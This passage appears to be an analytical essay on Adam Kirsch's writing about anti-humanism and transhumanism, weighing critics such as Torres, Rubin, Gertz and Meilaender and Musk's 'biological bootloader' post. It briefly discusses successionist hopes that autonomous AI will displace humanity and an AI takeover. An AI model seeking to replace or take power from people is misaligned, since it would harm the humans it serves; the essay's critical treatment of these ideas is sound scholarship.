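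The successionists weaken two of the objections to Kirsch. They think AIs could become our moral superiors, so they are closer than Cooper's transhumanists to the anti-humanists' low opinion of us. They also ask humanity to make way for something better, which is a sacrifice in a sense that Kurzweil's immortality isn't. But Kirsch compares anti-humanism with transhumanism as a whole, and many transhumanists hope to be around for the future they describe. The successionists also want to fill the universe with minds, while his anti-humanists see no need for them.

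### Replacing people and transforming them

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, thinks the word "successionism" hides how common the wish for a posthuman future is. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) doesn't discuss Kirsch but distinguishes two views. Successionists want to build autonomous machines that would displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Other people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to be transformed versions of ourselves. Torres counts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in this second group because he signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitized after his death.

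The investor Peter Thiel wants a more bodily transformation. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, describes an interview in which Thiel was asked whether the human race should endure and hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program that simulated him.

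Torres counts both replacement and transformation as favouring extinction. In the first step of the argument, people create posthumans or become posthuman themselves. In the second, the posthumans replace everybody else. Some people accept the first step but reject the second, hoping that humans and posthumans can live side by side. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and finds it totally implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans who ran the world and would keep using resources that the posthumans could put to other purposes. Our species would therefore soon die out.

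Ćirković considers the same prospect and doesn't expect that outcome. Some evidence from biology does support Torres. After brown tree snakes reached Guam in the mid-twentieth century, they wiped out most of its native forest birds. But the snakes didn't care about the birds, whereas people who build or become posthumans could try to make sure that somebody cared about us. Bostrom, for one, suggested that a superintelligence might leave us the whole Milky Way.

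Even if Torres is right about what would happen, not everybody who accepts the first step necessarily wants the second, since some may be naive about where it leads. This matters for Kirsch because he says that both camps imagine worlds from which we have disappeared "rightfully". Torres's forecast supports the claim that we would disappear, but only some of the people Torres describes think it would be right.

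### Musk's bootloader

On 5 October 2026 Musk posted on X that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Torres (2026) collects some of the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thought the post showed that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took him to mean that humans are building a successor species.

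That is a natural reading, but the post was partly a callback to an old one. In August 2014, Musk wrote that he hoped we were *not* just the biological boot loader, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts. Pearl's (2026) *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Musk had just adopted President Trump's preferred name for AI. Another user then pointed out that Musk was already calling it "SI" in 2014, and Musk replied with the bootloader post.

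Musk may have come to welcome what he once feared. Or he may have meant that if we turn out to be a bootloader, spreading intelligence to the stars would be a good result, whether or not people went along. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he recast his old warning as a possible success while keeping his concerns about AI safety. The metaphor doesn't settle which he meant, because a bootloader normally stays on the computer after it has done its job. One sentence on X is not enough to call Musk a successionist, especially since Page once accused him of taking humanity's side.

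### Have the camps become allies?

Kirsch predicts a political alliance between the two camps but names no campaign, organization or law on which they have worked together. Cooper and Ćirković both discuss the prospect, and they name none either.

Anti-humanism and transhumanism come closest to being one revolt in their views on having children. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Torres quotes, has said that he meets people working in AI who think it would be unethical to have human babies, because parents might become attached to the biological world when they ought to be committed to the AI of the future. Antinatalists also object to having babies, but for completely different reasons, and Lanier doesn't describe the two groups working together. Cooper thinks many transhumanists would welcome a smaller population of scientifically educated people. But Musk, probably the most famous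 person associated with transhumanism, has warned for years that falling birth rates endanger civilization.

The philosopher Nolen Gertz, reviewing the book for Commonweal, suggests that anti-humanists and transhumanists could help each other without cooperating. If anti-humanists persuade people that humanity is doomed, spending money on digital immortality may seem more sensible than spending it on the climate. The data centers needed for digital beings then use huge amounts of electricity, which worsens environmental damage and makes the anti-humanists more convincing. Gertz presents this as a danger but doesn't show that it has happened. The alliance would also be odd, because each side would help the other by making the world worse by its own standards.

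Electricity is the most obvious source of conflict between the camps. In his book, Kirsch imagines that they "could converge on an ideal of extinction", with virtual beings who do less harm to the planet than we do. Gertz's point about data centers is a good reason to doubt that they would. Kirsch told City Journal that Paul Kingsnorth wants to escape industrial civilization altogether, not just make it use less energy, so it is hard to see how Kingsnorth could support the machines that mind uploading would need. Kirsch also wondered in the interview whether a green government might one day impose sanctions on oil-producing countries. In a dispute like that, anti-humanists and the builders of energy-intensive AI would probably be on opposite sides.

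Some of the opposition between transhumanism and anti-humanism is already explicit. Ćirković wants transhumanists to organize against anti-humanism, and he calls it "ludicrous" to think that anti-humanism could prevail worldwide.

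## Does Kirsch defend humanity against these thinkers?

Kirsch never argues in the essay that humanity should go on. He lays out what anti-humanists and transhumanists believe, largely in their own words. He says their forecasts could matter even if they never come true, and he ends by predicting that the two camps may become allies. He does tease Kurzweil a little for talking about the universe's "ultimate destiny", an odd phrase for a materialist, and he grants that an AI takeover would be bad for the people alive at the time.

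Kirsch explains views from the inside and tends to drop phrases like "transhumanists believe" after a sentence or two, so it can be hard to tell whose opinion he is expressing. In The Atlantic he says flatly that building computers taught us that "the brain itself is a computer made of organic tissue." Near the end he writes that the revolt gives a "convincing" answer to the question of why humanity exists. He probably means that its followers find it convincing, but he doesn't say so.

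### Replies to the essay

Few published replies address the essay, and readers' letters about it in The Atlantic are hard to find. Most critics responded to the book instead.

The earliest reply, the Patheos post of December 2022, is friendly. Its author, who teaches philosophy and writes the blog Freelance Christianity, rather likes the transhumanists' optimism. Kirsch had suggested that we might be to AI what God was to humanity after giving us free will, with no right to step in when the creation goes wrong. The blogger thinks this comparison brings out a point Christians often miss, that God made a world God can no longer control. The post ends with Kirsch's line about giving our life meaning by giving it up, and the comment "I think I've heard that one before." Its epigraph is from the Gospel of John: "He who loves his life will lose it."

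The resemblance is real, but the epigraph is only half of the verse, and the other half promises eternal life. Kirsch draws this contrast himself in the book. Many religions, he writes, expect the end to transform us, whereas extinction "implies that our disappearance will change nothing" (quoted in Oliver Wiseman, *It's the End of the World as They Know It*, Washington Free Beacon).

Christianity Today turned part of the essay into a sermon illustration for preachers. The editors reprinted two paragraphs and introduced them by saying that "a large group of philosophers and scientists" wants our time on Earth to end, though Kirsch had written only of a "disparate group". They also added a sentence from much earlier in the essay, saying that anti-humanism rejects humanity's role as Earth's protagonist. In its new position the sentence seems to be about the word "Anthropocene", so a preacher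 might conclude that anyone who uses the word wants humanity to lose that role.

### What Kirsch says he believes

Kirsch's interviews are about the book. The page for his Commonweal podcast interview quotes him asking whether the existence of Homo sapiens is "an absolute value", a question he thinks is becoming practical, but it doesn't quote an answer.

Kirsch was more open with the John Templeton Foundation. He said he shares the instinctive revulsion many people feel at a future cut off from the human past, "because I'm a humanities person." He might once have argued that we must fight these developments to preserve what we value, but writing the book showed him the weakness of that argument. He said people keep pursuing beliefs and technologies even when they know they don't want to go where these lead. He thinks the important thing is to look directly at what is likely to happen.

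Some of Kirsch's own examples count against this claim about history, because they show that people do sometimes turn back. After Carson wrote *Silent Spring*, the United States banned most uses of DDT. Kirsch mentions the thinning of the ozone layer, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, and the layer has begun to recover. In The American Scholar he describes He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and was condemned worldwide and sentenced to three years in prison. Even if nobody could stop the revolt, it might still be wrong, and Kirsch wouldn't have to be neutral about it.

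Reviewers of the book disagree about where Kirsch stands. Randall thinks he is alerting humanists to a danger, and Wiseman calls him an "even-handed skeptic" who is clearly disturbed. Cooper detects a quietist tone. Kidd reads the conclusion as misanthropic because Kirsch writes that the revolt "casts doubt on the goodness of the human species", and he finds it hard to disagree. But Kidd also sees in the book a neglected alternative to cheering or fighting, in which people could withdraw a little, want less and look after what is near them.

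### Rubin's charge of surrender

Rubin, reviewing the book in The New Atlantis, expected a humanist to sharply rebut the advocates of extinction, but he thinks Kirsch surrenders to them.

Rubin thinks part of the problem is that Kirsch is too impressed by the fact that every species eventually dies out. Rubin answers that every person dies too, and we don't take this to justify suicide or murder. He is plainly right, because the fact that something will end is no reason to end it now or to be pleased when it ends.

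Kirsch also thinks humanists are trapped, because if they say that progress must stop somewhere, they behave like reactionaries and betray the freedom, reason and moral autonomy they claim to honour. Rubin replies that this assumes their opponents support those values. Scientific materialism makes freedom hard to explain, and an environmental programme that ended humanity quickly would leave people very little choice. He adds that even if we could someday upload minds, it wouldn't follow that we should. A simpler reply is that humanists can argue that an idea is bad without banning it, which is consistent with their commitment to reason.

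On the question of limits, Kirsch argues against Leon Kass, a conservative bioethicist who opposed human cloning. Kass wrote that "in some crucial cases" repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason can't completely put into words. Kirsch objects in The American Scholar that if we let disgust decide, reason "falls silent when it most needs to be heard." He points out that racial mixing and homosexuality once disgusted most people too. "Test-tube babies" seemed sinister in 1978, but some eight million people have now been born through IVF.

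Rubin thinks Kirsch has misunderstood Kass, who never said that all repugnance was wise. In Rubin's view, disgust at incest or cloning is a reason to start thinking, and Kass went on to think about cloning at length. Kass's 1997 essay supports Rubin, since Kass writes there that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But this defence makes the principle much weaker. If repugnance is only a reason to start thinking, a humanist still has to give reasons for objecting to what repels us.

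Rubin is harshest about the book's last sentence, where Kirsch hopes we won't have "the bad luck to be born into the last generation". Rubin thinks Kirsch is wishing the consequences of his own advocacy on somebody else. He calls this irresponsible in the sense used by the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought we have a duty to keep humanity in existence.

That reading goes too far, because people don't describe the arrival of something they want as bad luck. The sentence sounds like it comes from someone who thinks the end is coming and dreads it, which is fatalism rather than advocacy. Rubin has a stronger point when he complains that Kirsch offers only hope, since we could also try to prevent the end.

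### Is it really a sacrifice?

Kirsch explains the revolt's appeal by saying that people create value through what they are willing to give up. This requires that they care about the thing and that it is theirs to give.

Most transhumanists fail the first condition, as Rubin saw. It would be strange to call what they offer a sacrifice. Kirsch's extract in The American Scholar describes lives lasting centuries, brains quicker than Einstein's and a right to have green skin. Kirsch reports that they answer Kass with the libertarian argument that people who feel "too much power, health, and pleasure" would injure their dignity can decline the enhancements.

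Kirsch seems to have noticed this himself. In *The Tyranny of Transhumanism* (Compact, September 2025), he discusses a conversation between Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72 at the time, that Chinese television microphones picked up. Putin talked about organ transplants and even immortality, and Xi said people might live to 150 in this century. Kirsch found it clarifying to hear "aging tyrants" on the subject. Neither man wanted the technology in order to make way for others.

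Anti-humanists fit the pattern better, but the more they despise humanity, the less they sacrifice by giving it up. Kirsch's explanation would suit someone who loved human beings and chose nature anyway, and the people he quotes don't sound like that. Benatar thinks a child who is never born loses nothing, so any real sacrifice is made by the would-be parents, who may be giving up something they want.

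This leads to the second condition. You can decide not to have children, but you can't end the species unless everyone else does the same or is forced to. Sacrificing people who haven't agreed isn't self-sacrifice. When Kirsch writes that "we" give our life meaning by giving it up, his "we" includes both the people who choose extinction and those who haven't agreed to it.

Rubin adds that nobody would be left to know what the sacrifice had achieved. Anti-humanists can reply that a forest matters even if nobody is there to see it. Rubin also says that without people nobody could deflect the next big asteroid. This is a better point because it appeals to something anti-humanists care about, but asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs are extremely rare, and people destroy habitats every day.

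### What would be left to do?

Kirsch writes in the book that if we knew our species would disappear in fifty years, the projects that give our lives meaning would become absurd. Rubin thinks they would be even more absurd if extinction were the plan. Unless everyone died at once, people would have to keep working until the last day, knowing that their work led nowhere. They would have little reason to maintain a bridge that somebody will need to take down, or to build institutions if AI is going to solve our problems and take over.

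He gets the reasoning behind this partly from Kant, who noticed that progress asks each generation to work for things it won't live to enjoy. That is bearable because our descendants will enjoy them. Rubin is willing to consider the claim that death helps give an individual life its meaning, but he thinks this depends on our being links in a chain of generations, which the death of the species would break.

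Kirsch describes a scene from *Children of Men* that illustrates much the same point, but he doesn't use it as an objection. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler did, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He used the infertility story from the P. D. James novel the film is based on to argue that much of what we value depends on other people living after us, even if we never meet them.

This is the best argument against the revolt in Rubin's review, though it has limits. Some activities, such as nursing the sick or playing the piano, would still be worthwhile for the last generation. The timing of extinction matters too, since extinction in ten thousand years is no reason to neglect a bridge today. Transhumanists can say that our successors will carry on our work, though Kirsch suggests in the essay that our greatest achievements might sound to an AI like a coyote's howl. A convinced anti-humanist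 could accept everything Rubin says about the misery of the last people and still think extinction is justified.

### Gertz on who is to blame

In a Commonweal symposium on Kirsch's book, Gertz says he thinks Kirsch should have challenged anti-humanists' use of the word "humanity". Large companies and governments drive climate change, and plenty of people have done very little to cause it. Writers such as Jason W. Moore and Donna Haraway therefore prefer to call the age the "Capitalocene". Gertz calls anti-humanism a "public-relations victory" for the organizations doing the damage, because they can carry on as before and blame human nature.

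Kirsch does give the anti-humanists' answer in the book, and Gertz quotes it. They think the corruption goes deeper than today's governments and corporations, and that people have been destroyers from the beginning. There is some evidence for this, since hunters probably helped to wipe out the mammoths long before corporations existed. But even if every human society has done some harm, a subsistence farmer and an oil executive haven't done the same harm, and a newborn baby hasn't done any, so it is hard to see how condemning all of them could be just. This objection is stronger against the essay than against the book, because in The Atlantic Kirsch writes about "humanity" and "we" throughout and doesn't discuss which people are responsible.

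Gertz also thinks Kirsch concedes too much to transhumanists when he repeats that the mind has a completely material basis and that the brain is a computer. Nobody has explained how a physical thing can be conscious, and Gertz sees the hope of moving a mind to new hardware, as if it were software, as a return to the old split between mind and body.

Gertz runs together two claims, that the mind is physical and that the brain is a computer. The mind could be entirely physical and still not be software. If thinking depends on living tissue, a computer simulating a brain might not think, just as a computer simulating a storm doesn't get wet. So Kirsch can believe in a material mind without accepting that minds can be uploaded. He needed an argument that the brain is a computer, and he doesn't give one in the essay.

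### Birth and delight

The theologian Gilbert Meilaender, also writing about the book in Commonweal, says both camps object to the same thing about humanity, which is birth. Anti-humanists want it to stop, while transhumanists hope to make it unnecessary. Meilaender defends birth on Christian grounds, arguing that if God took a human body, the body is part of who we are and we needn't try to escape it. He says Christians don't have to believe that life on Earth will last forever, because they hope for a different kind of life. In the meantime, he thinks they should pass on the life they have, and he borrows the phrase "the risk of birth" from a poem by Madeleine L'Engle.

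Readers who don't share Meilaender's faith can still use an example he takes from the philosopher Larry Temkin. A grandmother of 60, a mother of 35 and a daughter of 9 are at very different stages of life. If they were 10,060, 10,035 and 10,009, their age differences would hardly matter. Very long lives would take away something many people love about families, even if nobody died. But Meilaender's answer to the anti-humanists depends much more on faith. Benatar would say that parents who have a child choose a risk that the child has to bear.

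Randall, who also reviewed the book, thinks humanists should explain what is enjoyable about human life instead of relying on repugnance. He suspects that despair and disgust are too exhausting to last more than a generation or two, so he expects anti-humanism to fade, though it could do great damage first. Transhumanism worries him more because it offers delight. He thinks we are more likely to give up our bodies "because the alternative is more fun" than because we hate being human.

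### Does describing the revolt help to spread it?

Rubin says Kirsch has helped spread the ideas he describes, and that the book is evidence of their growing influence. Gertz complains more mildly that by leaving out basic criticisms, Kirsch makes the views look more convincing than they are.

This is partly right. Kirsch took people who mostly want nothing to do with one another and gave them a common name, a moral purpose and "high ethical ambitions". That is a very favorable introduction for anti-humanists to get in a national magazine. He could have been fair without it, by explaining Benatar's reasoning accurately and then saying what was wrong with it.

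But the known responses don't show that the essay or the book won converts to anti-humanism. The people who took up Kirsch's work were mostly alarmed by the revolt or already opposed to it, and many were religious. The Baptist theologian Albert Mohler interviewed him for Thinking in Public's *The New Religion of Artificial Intelligence and Its Threat to Human Dignity* (2023). Russell Moore talked to him about Jewish and Christian views of human nature in Christianity Today's *Are We Miracle or Machine?*. Kidd comes closest to agreeing with the anti-humanists, but he was already writing a book on misanthropy, and he criticizes writers who call for mass death. This is weak evidence, since converts might keep quiet, but Rubin offers none to the contrary.

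Rubin, Gertz and Meilaender also relied on Kirsch's description to explain what they were rejecting, and Rubin himself calls it clear and fair-minded. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, another contributor to the Commonweal symposium on the book, accepts that new media could push these marginal views into the mainstream, but he expects critical thinking to hold up against them. So Rubin's charge that Kirsch spreads these ideas is mostly unproven. His better complaint is that Kirsch gave up on a humanist reply too early, when several good ones were available.
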